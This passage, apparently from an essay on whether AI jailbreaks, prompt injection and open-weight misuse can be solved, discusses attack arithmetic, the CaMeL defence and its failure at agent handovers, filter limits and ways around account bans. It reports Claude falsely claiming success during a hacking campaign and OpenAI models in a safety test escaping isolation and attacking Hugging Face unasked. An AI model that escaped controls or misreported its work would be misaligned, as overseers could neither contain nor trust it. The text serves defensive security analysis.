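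Gleave has become more hopeful. He has worked on adversarial robustness for a decade and, according to the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, was until recently fairly pessimistic that anyone could build effective defences against people who want to use AI to do as much harm as possible. The podcast's introduction links his change of view to the rise of models that reason before they answer. FAR.AI's first recommendation to developers is to monitor that reasoning.

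The podcast's introduction links his change of view to the rise of models that reason before they answer. The first of FAR.AI's recommendations to developers is to monitor that reasoning.

### The models of late 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported another large improvement. It said Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's own jailbreak tests for hacking, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra therefore did not refuse 8.5 per cent of requests, about a fifth of Sol's 41 per cent.

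Those percentages cover only the model's own refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol did well in FAR.AI's test even though it refused only 59 per cent of the requests in OpenAI's test, probably because separate classifiers blocked much of what the model didn't refuse. An attacker facing Astra has to get past similar classifiers as well as the better-trained model.

Refusal rates can also give false reassurance because attackers can try again. If each of ten different attempts had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, at least one would succeed about 59 per cent of the time. In practice the attempts would not be independent, and OpenAI might notice the account and close it. For users OpenAI considers high-risk, it has trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests that could serve good or bad ends.

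In its own tests, OpenAI tried jailbreaks from earlier rounds on Astra to make sure that fixed weaknesses had not returned, and ran new automated searches with its latest attack software.

More encouragingly, OpenAI found that Astra handled unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refused fewer harmless ones. Anthropic had accepted more false positives in June to close one gap, but OpenAI's result shows that a developer can sometimes improve on both measures. If that continues, developers will be able to contain misuse while refusing fewer harmless requests, even if nobody finds a complete fix.

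### Has misuse followed the number of jailbreaks?

Timm and colleagues cite cases of lone attackers who used AI models to plan shootings and bombings, terrorist groups that used them for combat and daily operations, and states that used them in cyberattacks. But their list does not separate users who got past a safeguard from those whose questions the model simply answered.

Much misuse needs no jailbreak. Someone running a covert political campaign wants fluent posts in several languages, and a fraudster wants polite emails. A model can't refuse such requests without refusing millions of honest users, so companies mostly rely on finding and closing abusive accounts. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, including influence operations, scams and hacking groups. It found that these networks mainly used its models to do familiar things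 faster. It also estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to carry them out.

Jailbreaks have mattered more in hacking, where at least one has clearly led to real misuse. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had got past Claude's safeguards, used the model to attack about 30 organisations, and broken into a small number of them. Claude did most of the work, although it sometimes falsely reported success.

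Making jailbreaks impossible might stop only a small share of the criminals who use an AI model. Suppose there are 1,000 of them, and 900 ask only for things the model does for everyone. The other 100 need a jailbreak. If the developer makes jailbreaks impossible and 60 of those 100 switch to another company's model, the fix stops 40 criminals, or 4 per cent of the total. The fix may still be well worth making, because the people who need a jailbreak are likely to include those with the most dangerous plans.

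The known cases of misuse seem to have become more serious as models became more capable, even while the best safeguards were improving. This suggests that harm does not simply follow the number of jailbreaks, or it would have been worst when experts could break leading models in ten minutes. The trend is only an impression, since nobody has a reliable count. Developers see what happens on their own services and choose which cases to publish, and a rise in reported cases may mean that they have become better at finding them.

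Several things may explain why so many jailbreaks have not led to more visible harm. Few people want to commit mass murder, and those who do still need materials, skill and time. A jailbroken answer may also add little to what they could find elsewhere, but that reason is becoming weaker. In one study by the AI Security Institute, people without a scientific background used either leading AI models or the internet alone to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Writing a protocol is still a long way from carrying it out, but the group with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one. If 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 54 per cent of the AI group would have.

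Anthropic said on 12 June that it had received no reports of a Fable 5 jailbreak leading to harm. The model had been public for three days, so this was weak evidence of safety, but it shows that the government acted on the harm a jailbreak might cause rather than on harm already done.

Misuse can also move to models that have no working safeguards. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability, a smaller gap than it had measured through most of 2025. Even if no closed model could be jailbroken, criminals might have to wait only about half a year for a model with similar abilities that they could download and alter. The institute calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", and defenders can use it to find and repair flaws before attackers have equally good tools.

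## Do jailbreaks and AI misuse resemble the solved problems or the permanent ones?

The answer depends on the AI problem. Jailbreaks of a closed model, which people can use only through its developer's service, most resemble spam. Nobody knows how to end jailbreaks, but a developer that keeps spending on defenses can probably keep them rare. Prompt injection is closer to SQL injection, except that the fix for prompt injection is incomplete and makes the product less useful. Misuse of open-weight models most resembles malware on ordinary PCs, because nobody controls all the machines that run them.

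The table scores each problem on the six questions from the older cases, where a "yes" is good news for the defender.

| | Jailbreaks of a closed model | Prompt injection | Misuse of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separable by construction | No | Partly | Partly |
| Fixer bears the cost | Partly | Partly | No |
| Retrying is costly | Partly | No | No |
| One party in control | Yes | Partly | No |
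| Few false positives | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Progress favours defence | Partly | Partly | No |

All seven solved problems scored a clear "yes" for separation, and none of these three does. The cost scores are the most debatable. A terrorist attack would harm the public far more than the developer whose model helped plan it, but Anthropic lost 19 days of business with Fable 5 over one jailbreak. A company that publishes open weights loses little when a stranger misuses a copy.

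### Why the cure for SQL injection has no counterpart

Parameterised queries work because a database engine handles commands and data differently. David C argued in December 2025 that a language model makes no such distinction. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token.

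Developers can mark the email as data, or train the model to give priority to their own instructions. David C thinks these measures are worthwhile because they make attacks harder. But developers are trying to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that has none built in, so he thinks there's a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection.

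He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using powers the attacker lacks. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary one, but he argues that with a language model they can only limit the damage when someone confuses it. They should therefore assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can use, and ask how bad that would be.

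He recommends that a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the material it is reading. For example, an assistant may be able to read your inbox, search your files and send messages, but while it is reading a stranger's email, it should be able to do only what you would let that stranger do. He also warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. He thinks a wave of breaches like the one SQL injection caused may follow if developers build AI into most applications without planning for these attacks.

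OpenAI reached a similar view from its own experience. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains that the most effective attacks now resemble the tricks con artists use on people. Outside researchers reported one such attack in 2025, an email posing as routine office business that worked in half of the tests. Spotting such an email is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the facts needed to check it.

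OpenAI compares an AI agent to an employee who handles customer complaints and can give refunds. Some customers will lie, so the employer caps the refunds instead of relying on the employee never to be fooled. Similarly, OpenAI's software is supposed to detect when ChatGPT is about to send a third party information from a conversation, and either block the transfer or ask the user first. Asking helps only if users read the question before clicking "yes".

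Even a perfect boundary between instructions and data would not stop jailbreaks. It would protect against prompt injection, where the hostile text comes from somebody the model shouldn't obey, but a jailbreak comes from the user, whose instructions the model is there to follow. Similarly, a parameterised query doesn't protect a database from its own administrator. The developer of a closed model therefore has to detect misuse by judging what each request is for.

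### Restricting what an agent can do

Several groups have designed agents that stay fairly safe even when somebody fools the model. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) gives the common principle: once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. An early and influential example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025. It uses two models and some ordinary software:

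1. A user asks the agent to find the notes of Monday's meeting and email a summary to Ana.
2. A planning model sees only this request and a description of the available tools. It writes a short program that finds the notes, has them summarised and sends the result to Ana.
3. A second model reads the notes and writes the summary. It has no access to tools such as email.
4. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each piece of data came from. It can also enforce rules, such as never sending private data to somebody who has no right to see it.

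If the notes contain a hidden instruction to email them to a competitor, the planning model never receives it. The second model may try to follow the instruction, but it can't send anything. An attacker can still corrupt the summary, so Ana may read something false, but can't add a step to the program.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL on teams of agents that pass work to one another. They tried 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9 per cent succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2 per cent with it. Most of the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, against which 36.1 and 24.6 per cent of the attacks had succeeded. Even without CaMeL, only 1.5 per cent succeeded against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the attacks may have been too weak for GPT-5.5, since a large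 public competition found attacks that worked on every leading model it tested.

The few attacks that got past CaMeL all exploited the handover between agents. One agent correctly treated a piece of text as untrusted, but then included it in its instructions to a second agent, which treated the whole message as coming from its user. This was a flaw in the design, because under fairly mild assumptions, any such team of agents that reads untrusted material can receive some request that makes it vulnerable in this way. An extended version of CaMeL also keeps instructions and data apart during handovers, and none of the attacks succeeded against it.

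Both versions make agents less useful. CaMeL lowered agents' completion rate on a set of industrial maintenance tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The extended version lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the strongest two. Running costs rise too. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that with an older OpenAI model, CaMeL nearly tripled the input and output text for a typical task.

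CaMeL makes agents less useful mainly because the planning model has to write its program before any model has read the data. An ordinary agent can open a file, find that it needs a second one, and fetch it, but a CaMeL agent can fetch the second file only if the program already provides for it. A request such as "do what my manager's email asks" is even harder to handle because the steps are in the email, which the planner must not read.

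The same difficulty is worse for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner prepare for many possible screens in advance. Its plans contained about 40 branches, compared with about four when agents work through simpler tools, and leading models kept at most 57 per cent of their normal performance. Attackers could no longer insert new actions, but they could still steer the agent down a branch already in the plan by deceiving it about what was on the screen. For example, they could disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice. The extra checks against this again rely on detecting attacks, and Foerster and colleagues expect any such check to fail some of the time.

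A sound design can also have flaws in its software. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's record of where data came from can miss some indirect connections, and that their version has the same weakness. Immobilisers had a comparable problem when manufacturers chose weak cryptographic keys.

Prompt injection therefore gets a "partly" for separation, and how much separation helps depends on the agent's job. An agent that files expense claims follows nearly the same steps every time, so it loses little by planning ahead. A general assistant loses much more, and its users may prefer to accept the risk. Developers took well over a decade to adopt parameterised queries widely, even though they have almost no drawbacks for a website. A fix that makes one task in seven fail could easily spread more slowly, unless better models keep reducing that failure rate.

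### What can a filter miss?

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that filters on a model's requests and answers can't always work. For some language models, there are harmful requests that no filter of a certain kind can tell from harmless ones. The proof makes three main assumptions:

1. Some puzzles are quick to set but take at least a known amount of computing to solve. Cryptographers commonly assume this, though nobody has proved it.
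2. The filter runs much faster than the model it guards.
3. The filter can test the model but can't see its internal workings.

Roughly speaking, the filter lacks the time the model has to work out what a request means. This limit is realistic because a filter has to check every request, and a slow one would be expensive. According to Quanta Magazine, other researchers later used a much simpler version of the idea to get harmful answers past the filters of several commercial models.

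Filters on answers have a separate limit. Ball and colleagues describe situations in which even a filter with more computing power than the model will fail, because working out whether an answer would cause harm is so hard. Their example is a long business plan that saves money by subtly steering a company away from certain customers. Instructions for a weapon are much easier to recognise, so this limit matters less for the kinds of misuse that worry governments most.

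The proof resembles Cohen's proof about virus detectors. It shows that filters must fail for some models, though Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct may be contrived. The proof doesn't measure how many harmful requests get past the filters on a real product. NIST, the American standards agency, has published a related proof that no fixed set of guardrails can withstand every attacker who adapts. NIST concludes that developers should keep monitoring and updating their defences, as email providers have done for twenty years.

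A developer can also avoid the third assumption by looking inside its own model. The Cognitive Revolution lists two ways to do this among current defences: monitoring the model's internal activity and monitoring the reasoning it writes before answering. The proof doesn't rule these methods out or show that they work. A business or regulator that can only put a filter around somebody else's model can't use them.

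### Is AI easier to defend than email?

A closed model is much easier to supervise than email, which no single company sees in full and anybody can send from their own server. Every request to the model passes through the developer's service, so the developer can look for patterns across months of one customer's use and close accounts. It can also use AI to read far more conversations than its staff could. When it improves a filter, the new version protects every user at once, whereas some hospitals take over a year to install a software patch, according to The Cognitive Revolution.

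Adam Gleave of FAR.AI bases much of his new optimism on how long a harmful project takes. Fooling an image classifier only requires making it wrong about one picture, but getting detailed help with a weapon requires the model to understand the aim and keep cooperating for thousands of words without any monitor noticing. He says that even a jailbroken model tends to reveal in its written reasoning what it is about to do. He now thinks the defender has the advantage in this contest.

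Suppose a project takes 50 requests and a monitor has a 5 per cent chance of detecting each one. If the chances are independent, the monitor has about a 92 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of detecting at least one. A weak monitor can therefore be quite effective against long projects.

But this helps only if the attacker loses something when he is noticed. Anthropic has tried to block accounts based in China, yet Gleave says everyone he knows there has one, because resellers offer a cheap way around bans. If the attacker in the example can start again with a new account after each ban, he has a slightly better than even chance of finishing the project unnoticed within nine attempts. Gleave suggests a minimum deposit, which would make new accounts more expensive without requiring customers to prove who they are.

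Developers also have to keep legitimate customers. In biology they can block many harmless questions without losing many customers, because few ask about anything close to a weapon. When Gleave asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, it treated this as a biology question and passed him to a weaker model, which was a small nuisance. In hacking, the dangerous work looks much like ordinary programming, which brings in much of the developers' revenue. Blocking hacking requests can also hurt defenders. Gleave gives the example of a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, where investigators had to use an open-weight model because closed ones refused to help with the analysis.

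Jailbreaks therefore meet the condition on control but only partly meet the one on false positives. A spam filter can put a doubtful email in a junk folder for the recipient to check, but this doesn't work for a doubtful AI request, because the person who would receive the answer is the one under suspicion.

### When one success is enough

A spam filter that misses one message in 1,000 is excellent, because the recipient can just delete that message. A safeguard with the same error rate may be useless against someone who needs a single dangerous answer and can keep asking.

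If each try has a probability p of success and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in n tries is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attacker who makes 1,000 independent tries, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of success, has a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, chance of succeeding at least once. He will average one success, but sometimes he will get two or three and sometimes none.

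| Chance of success per try | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

If a developer makes its safeguards ten times as reliable, an attacker needs ten times as many tries for the same chance of success. That helps if each try costs money or risks a ban, but if tries are free, a program can make 10,000 almost as easily as 1,000. Goertzel concludes that developers should measure security over a whole campaign of requests instead of one request at a time.

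Real jailbreak attempts are not independent. If a safeguard blocks one version of a request, it will probably block similar versions, so 1,000 attempts may be worth far fewer independent ones. Repeated attempts can also expose the attacker. Suppose the developer closes an account after 20 suspicious requests and each new account requires a $50 deposit. Then 1,000 attempts will take 50 accounts and $2,500, and the developer will have 50 chances to notice that somebody keeps asking for the same thing. That price might deter an ordinary criminal, but probably not a well-funded group.

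A successful jailbreak also isn't yet a successful attack, and whether people can recover from an attack depends on the kind of harm. Goertzel points out that people can usually recover from a break-in to a computer system. They find the flaw and repair it, which makes the next attack a little harder. But repairing a flaw doesn't stop a pathogen that is already spreading. Email providers could let some spam through for years while they improved their filters, but governments can't accept some biological attacks while they improve their defenses.

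An attacker can also try another model, and FAR.AI found in tests that some leading models are much easier to jailbreak than others. Gleave expects that if every American developer copied the best safeguards, the remaining misuse would move to open-weight models, most of which come from China.

### Copies that nobody can recall

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it loses all its advantages over an email provider. An attacker can make unlimited attempts in private, and seldom needs many. Gleave says FAR.AI has tested every leading open-weight release and has never needed more than a few hours to defeat a model's safeguards.

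Some models can be misused without a jailbreak. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its weights (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). According to The Decoder, K3 was well behind the leading American models at hacking but ahead of the strongest earlier open-weight model. It helped develop attacks on software without objecting.

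Governments would also find it hard to keep such models out of use, because honest businesses like them. Fortune (2026) reported that the American companies Cursor and DoorDash were already using earlier Kimi models.

Goertzel argues that publishing weights can even make people safer. He reasons that a determined attacker will get a similar ability elsewhere, so closing one model mostly takes a tool away from defenders, who outnumber attackers and can use it to repair their systems first. This is plausible for software if defenders install the repairs. He concedes that the argument is much weaker for biology, because defending people against a pathogen is a different and slower job than making one.

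### Removing knowledge from the training data

Even if nobody can control how people use an open-weight model, its developer can decide what it learns. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried removing text related to biological threats before training. Software flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list. In one version, they removed all the flagged documents, about 8 per cent of the main training documents. In another, a small classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. The filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing as the training.

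O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics and did about as well as an unfiltered one on other subjects. They also tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models for 10,000 more steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, and the filtering remained substantially effective. Earlier protections for open-weight models had consistently failed within several hundred steps, and often much sooner.

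Filtering dangerous documents out of the training data is still detection, because software has to recognise them, but it faces almost no opponent. The scientists who wrote those documents weren't trying to get them past a filter, and nobody can change them in response to it. With a false positive, the developer loses one document out of hundreds of millions, which does much less harm than refusing a customer. After training, the protection no longer depends on recognising anything, so it works somewhat like separation by construction.

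However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it, such as web search results. Adding circuit breaking, the technique behind Dalrymple's failed forecast, helped with this. But none of the defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the information by searching may not gain much from the model anyway. Their tests measured factual knowledge, mainly with multiple-choice questions, rather than whether a model could help somebody carry out an attack. The retraining took only about 17 hours on two chips, so a serious group could try for much longer.

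Gleave thinks this kind of filtering should be standard. OpenAI used it for its open-weight model gpt-oss, but he says most developers are reluctant to change the most expensive stage of training.

Moonshot tried something similar for hacking. When it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had deliberately reduced the model's ability to attack computers (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). It had removed security-related material from two later stages of training but kept the general programming tasks. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of the company's own test, in which models had to exploit real software flaws.

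| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the new model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But without it, the model would have scored 57.2 points higher than K3, so the removal prevented only about a sixth of the gain (9.5 points). The test allowed three attempts at each task (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so a user willing to retry gets the full 81 per cent success rate.

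The method probably did less here than in biology for two reasons. First, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of K3, so removing material from the later stages could not undo what K3 had already learned. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, trained their models from scratch. Second, hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to improve. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still serve most customers well, but a model that doesn't understand how software fails would be a poor programmer.

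Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid making open-weight models the most capable hacking tools available, and it never claimed to have made K3.1 Pro harmless. It says the model is still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. If so, defenders had at least that long to use those stronger models on their own software before anyone could download K3.1 Pro.

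## What probability should the next such forecast get?

Suppose the head of an AI company forecasts: "By the end of 2029, no universal jailbreak will be found in any leading public model within a year of its release." A reasonable probability is about 5 per cent, and anything from 1 to 8 per cent is defensible. The figure depends heavily on how we define the forecast's terms and which past cases we compare it with.

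### Fixing the terms

The deadline is less clear than it looks. A model released in June 2029 won't have been public for a year until June 2030, which is too late to settle the forecast. So let the forecast cover every leading model released during 2028, with testers following each one for twelve months. All of those models have to hold out, because one universal jailbreak in one of them makes the forecast false. Four other terms need fixing:

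1. The leading public models are the most capable closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok. Open-weight models don't count, since testers already defeat their safeguards within hours.
2. A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets useful answers to more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as biology or hacking. The threshold is FAR.AI's.
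3. The judge is an outside body that sees confidential reports as well as public ones.
4. Skilled testers spend at least 1,000 paid hours on each model and design their attacks around its particular safeguards.

The forecast needs an outside judge because developers and attackers disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, and Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, point out that developers themselves grade the reports they receive, often by unpublished rules, and have a reason to play down the serious ones.

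The public may also never hear about a jailbreak. Researchers who join Anthropic's or OpenAI's bounty programmes for biological and chemical jailbreaks must sign agreements not to publish their findings without permission. Anthropic's agreement applies even after the company has fixed the problem. Google and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak that had produced guidance on making a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. A developer could therefore truthfully say that it had confirmed no universal jailbreak all year. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to receive such reports, grade them and notify every affected developer. If one exists by 2028, it could judge this forecast.

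The forecast also has to specify a minimum testing effort, or it could come true because nobody looked very hard. 0DIN, which runs a bounty programme for AI flaws, tried its catalogue of jailbreaks on three successive Anthropic models. 0DIN's *one jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* reports that 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. But the government's order cut the Fable test short, and 0DIN expected the 11 to rise.

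### Counting past cases

Laplace's rule, after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, is a simple way to turn past cases into a probability. If s of n past cases succeeded, the estimated chance that the next one will succeed is:

P = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so after five failures in a row the estimated chance of success is 1/7 rather than zero. It follows from assuming that the cases are alike and independent, and that every success rate between 0 and 100 per cent is equally likely before looking at any cases.

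| Past cases | Successes | Number | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam, malware, CAPTCHAs, advertising fraud and adversarial examples | 0 | 5 | 14% |
| The same five and the seven solved problems | 7 | 12 | 57% |
| The same twelve, counting only attacks eradicated everywhere | 2 | 12 | 21% |
| Years that unsolved problems have lasted | 0 | About 100 | 1% a year |

The last row is the sum of about 38 years of malware since companies began selling protection, 24 years of spam since Graham's essay, 22 years of advertising fraud since the warning from Google's finance chief, and 13 years of adversarial examples. A 1 per cent chance each year comes to about 3 per cent over three years.

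An optimist can therefore quote 57 per cent and a sceptic 3 per cent, both with correct arithmetic. Neither figure is a true base rate, because somebody chose the cases after seeing how they ended. The list includes spam because it is famous for lasting and the blue box because engineers got rid of it. Adding three more successes would raise the 57 per cent to 65, but we would know no more about jailbreaks. The count of years has the same defect, since it includes only problems that nobody has eradicated. Adding the blue box's thirty or so years, with its one eradication, would raise the annual figure to about 1.5 per cent.

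These problems also had no deadline. Separate telephone signalling counts as a success even though AT&T took decades to adopt it, while the head of the AI company has predicted a solution within three years.

### Forecasts that set a date

A better comparison is with earlier forecasts that also had deadlines. This history includes six, although only Gates and Dalrymple forecast a solution outright.

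| Forecaster and year | Forecast | Deadline | Eradicated by then? | Contained by then? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A blue-box seller, 1971 | AT&T will need twenty years to stop him | About 1991 | Nearly | Yes |
| Kleinfield, 1978 | Blue-box calls almost impossible in much of the United States | 1981 | No | Arguably |
| Ritchie and Menard, 1978 | Separate signalling on about 80% of lines between long-distance exchanges | 1985 | No | Arguably |
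| Gates, 2004 | Spam solved | January 2006 | No | For some users |
| Hypermind's forecasters, 2021 | An image classifier gets 70.4% of altered pictures right | June 2022 | No (66.6%) | No |
| Dalrymple, 2024 | Jailbreaks solved in principle | End of 2024 | No | Unclear |

The blue-box seller's forecast came closest to being right, and it allowed twenty years. The other five forecasts had deadlines of seven years or less, and in each case nobody eradicated the attack in time. Under Laplace's rule, those five failures give the next such forecast a 14 per cent chance of being right.

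The record is almost useless for estimating the chance of containment, because the estimate ranges from 14 per cent if none of the five short-dated forecasts counts as a success to 71 per cent if all four doubtful ones do. For example, AT&T lost so little to fraud in 1977 that blue boxes were arguably contained before the new signalling had spread.

Six forecasts are also a very small sample, and they aren't independent, since three concern the same telephone fraud. Famous failures may be over-represented too. With so few cases, the estimate depends heavily on the rule itself, which gives 50 per cent when there are no cases. If we had found twenty such forecasts and all had failed, the estimate would be below 5 per cent.

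### Adjusting for jailbreaks

The 14 per cent is therefore a generous starting estimate. The easiest way to adjust it is to consider the best-protected model first, and then whether the other three would also withstand attack.

The problem of jailbreaking a closed model lacks the separation by construction that all seven solved problems had. Halving the estimate to 7 per cent seems enough, because the choice of those seven cases may exaggerate how much separation matters. But the developer controls the whole service, and experts now need hours rather than minutes to jailbreak the best-defended systems, which might raise the estimate to 10 per cent.

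A higher probability would be hard to justify. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote on 3 August that a universal jailbreak had gotten the model to help with cyberattacks. Anthropic hopes only that it and its partners will find the major jailbreaks in its own models before criminals do.

If the best-protected model holds out for a year, the others have a better chance too, because their developers can copy its safeguards. Suppose each of the other three then has a 65 per cent chance. The probability that all four hold out is 0.10 × 0.65³, or 2.7 per cent. It would be about 1 per cent if each had a 50 per cent chance, and about 5 per cent if each had an 80 per cent chance. Higher chances would be optimistic, since in July two of the four developers had not adopted defences that their rivals were already using.

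The estimate depends heavily on the forecast's wording. If the company head had forecast that at least one leading model would survive the year, the estimate would be 10 per cent or more, roughly four times as high.

### Objections to the method

Some forecasters distrust this style of argument. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, recommended that people stop using the term. He had once urged them to take the outside view far more often than came naturally, but came to think the term was "easily abused" and covered too much. Drawing on his memory of hundreds of conversations, he listed the many things people did in its name, only one of which was counting how often similar events had happened. He objected to lumping these methods together but didn't reject them all.

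The estimate for jailbreaks shows why he has a point. The 14 per cent comes from counting very few cases. Halving it relies on an analogy with how other problems were solved, raising it again relies on the trend of jailbreaks becoming harder to find, and the 65 per cent is a guess. Calling the result "the outside view" would be misleading, because it depends on several personal judgements as well as the record.

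Critics can also argue that five past events, picked because they all ended the same way, are weak evidence about a sixth, much weaker than a trend that has followed a straight line for twenty years. And when two people disagree about the right reference class, the record can't settle it, because they disagree about which record to use. Defenders of the method reply that even a rough comparison with the past protects people from the worst errors of the inside view. That seems right for Gates, who could have made a better forecast in 2004 by asking how often anyone had ended a kind of computer crime within two years.

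AI may also put defenders in an unprecedented position. No email provider in 2004 could have had software invent new attacks on its filter for hundreds of thousands of hours, or read every suspicious message as carefully as a trained person would. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", in which AI can give defenders of computer systems a real advantage, but adds that the advantage may be temporary because AI helps attackers too. The new situation can also hurt defenders. In one of OpenAI's own security tests, run with reduced safeguards, its models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to attack.

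A forecaster can allow for an unprecedented change without throwing the record away. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that AI transforms the defence of models by 2028, and that the forecast would then have a 30 per cent chance of coming true. Otherwise it keeps its 2.7 per cent:

0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.027 = 0.054

That gives about 5 per cent. Starting from 5 per cent instead of 2.7 gives about 8, while someone who thinks a transformation has no chance and prefers the lowest estimate stays at 1. A reader who thinks the transformation is as likely as not gets 16 per cent. Readers who disagree can then see what they disagree about and look for evidence on that point instead of arguing about spam.

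### What can people forecast better?

A single successful jailbreak can prove wrong a forecast that jailbreaks will be "solved", so the outcome depends on the luckiest attacker. Quantities that change gradually are easier to predict and more useful to know.

A forecaster who predicts the cost of breaking a model has to specify which version of the attack tools will be used to measure it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* explains that FAR.AI's dollar figures show how hard an attack is to find with FAR.AI's own tools, not what anyone would pay for one, and that FAR.AI plans to update the tests as attacks evolve. If the tools stay as they were in 2026, a rising cost may mean only that developers have blocked the attacks of 2026. If FAR.AI keeps improving the tools, the cost could stay flat while safeguards get better, but it would be closer to what a real attacker faces.

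A forecaster can also predict the chance that a single jailbreak attempt will succeed. The security company Gray Swan tests new models as they come out and keeps its questions private so that they don't end up in training data. In November 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance of a jailbreak attempt getting help with chemical weapons at 1.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan has published this figure for 54 models, so a forecaster can extrapolate from the trend. But a jailbreak that works on one request is much less serious than a universal jailbreak.

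A developer could lower that figure by making its model refuse almost everything. The testing firm Artificial Analysis launched an index on 1 December that guards against this by requiring a model to answer harmless requests as well as refuse harmful ones. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes the index, which combines four public tests with one of the firm's own. The firm's own test uses common jailbreaking techniques, so a good score is little evidence that a model would resist an attack designed specifically for it.

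A forecast of how long experts will need to break a model should specify the team, the kind of request, and whether the testers may start from public attacks, as they did in the AI Security Institute's ten-minute jailbreak.

The share of harm that safeguards prevent matters most and is the hardest to measure, because nobody can observe how much harm there would have been without them. Researchers can approximate it with an experiment on a harmless task that needs similar skills. Suppose 20 per cent of people finish the task using only the internet, 50 per cent with an unprotected model, and 26 per cent with a protected one. The unprotected model adds 30 percentage points and the protected one adds 6, so the safeguards remove 80 per cent of the extra help. A forecast that this share will pass 90 per cent by 2029 would turn out clearly right or wrong, and it would still make sense if jailbreaks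 never end.

### Grading jailbreaks by severity

People who defend ordinary software stopped counting on a final fix long ago. They grade each new flaw to decide which to repair first, usually with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which has been in use for about two decades. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* asks what AI companies can learn from that scale.

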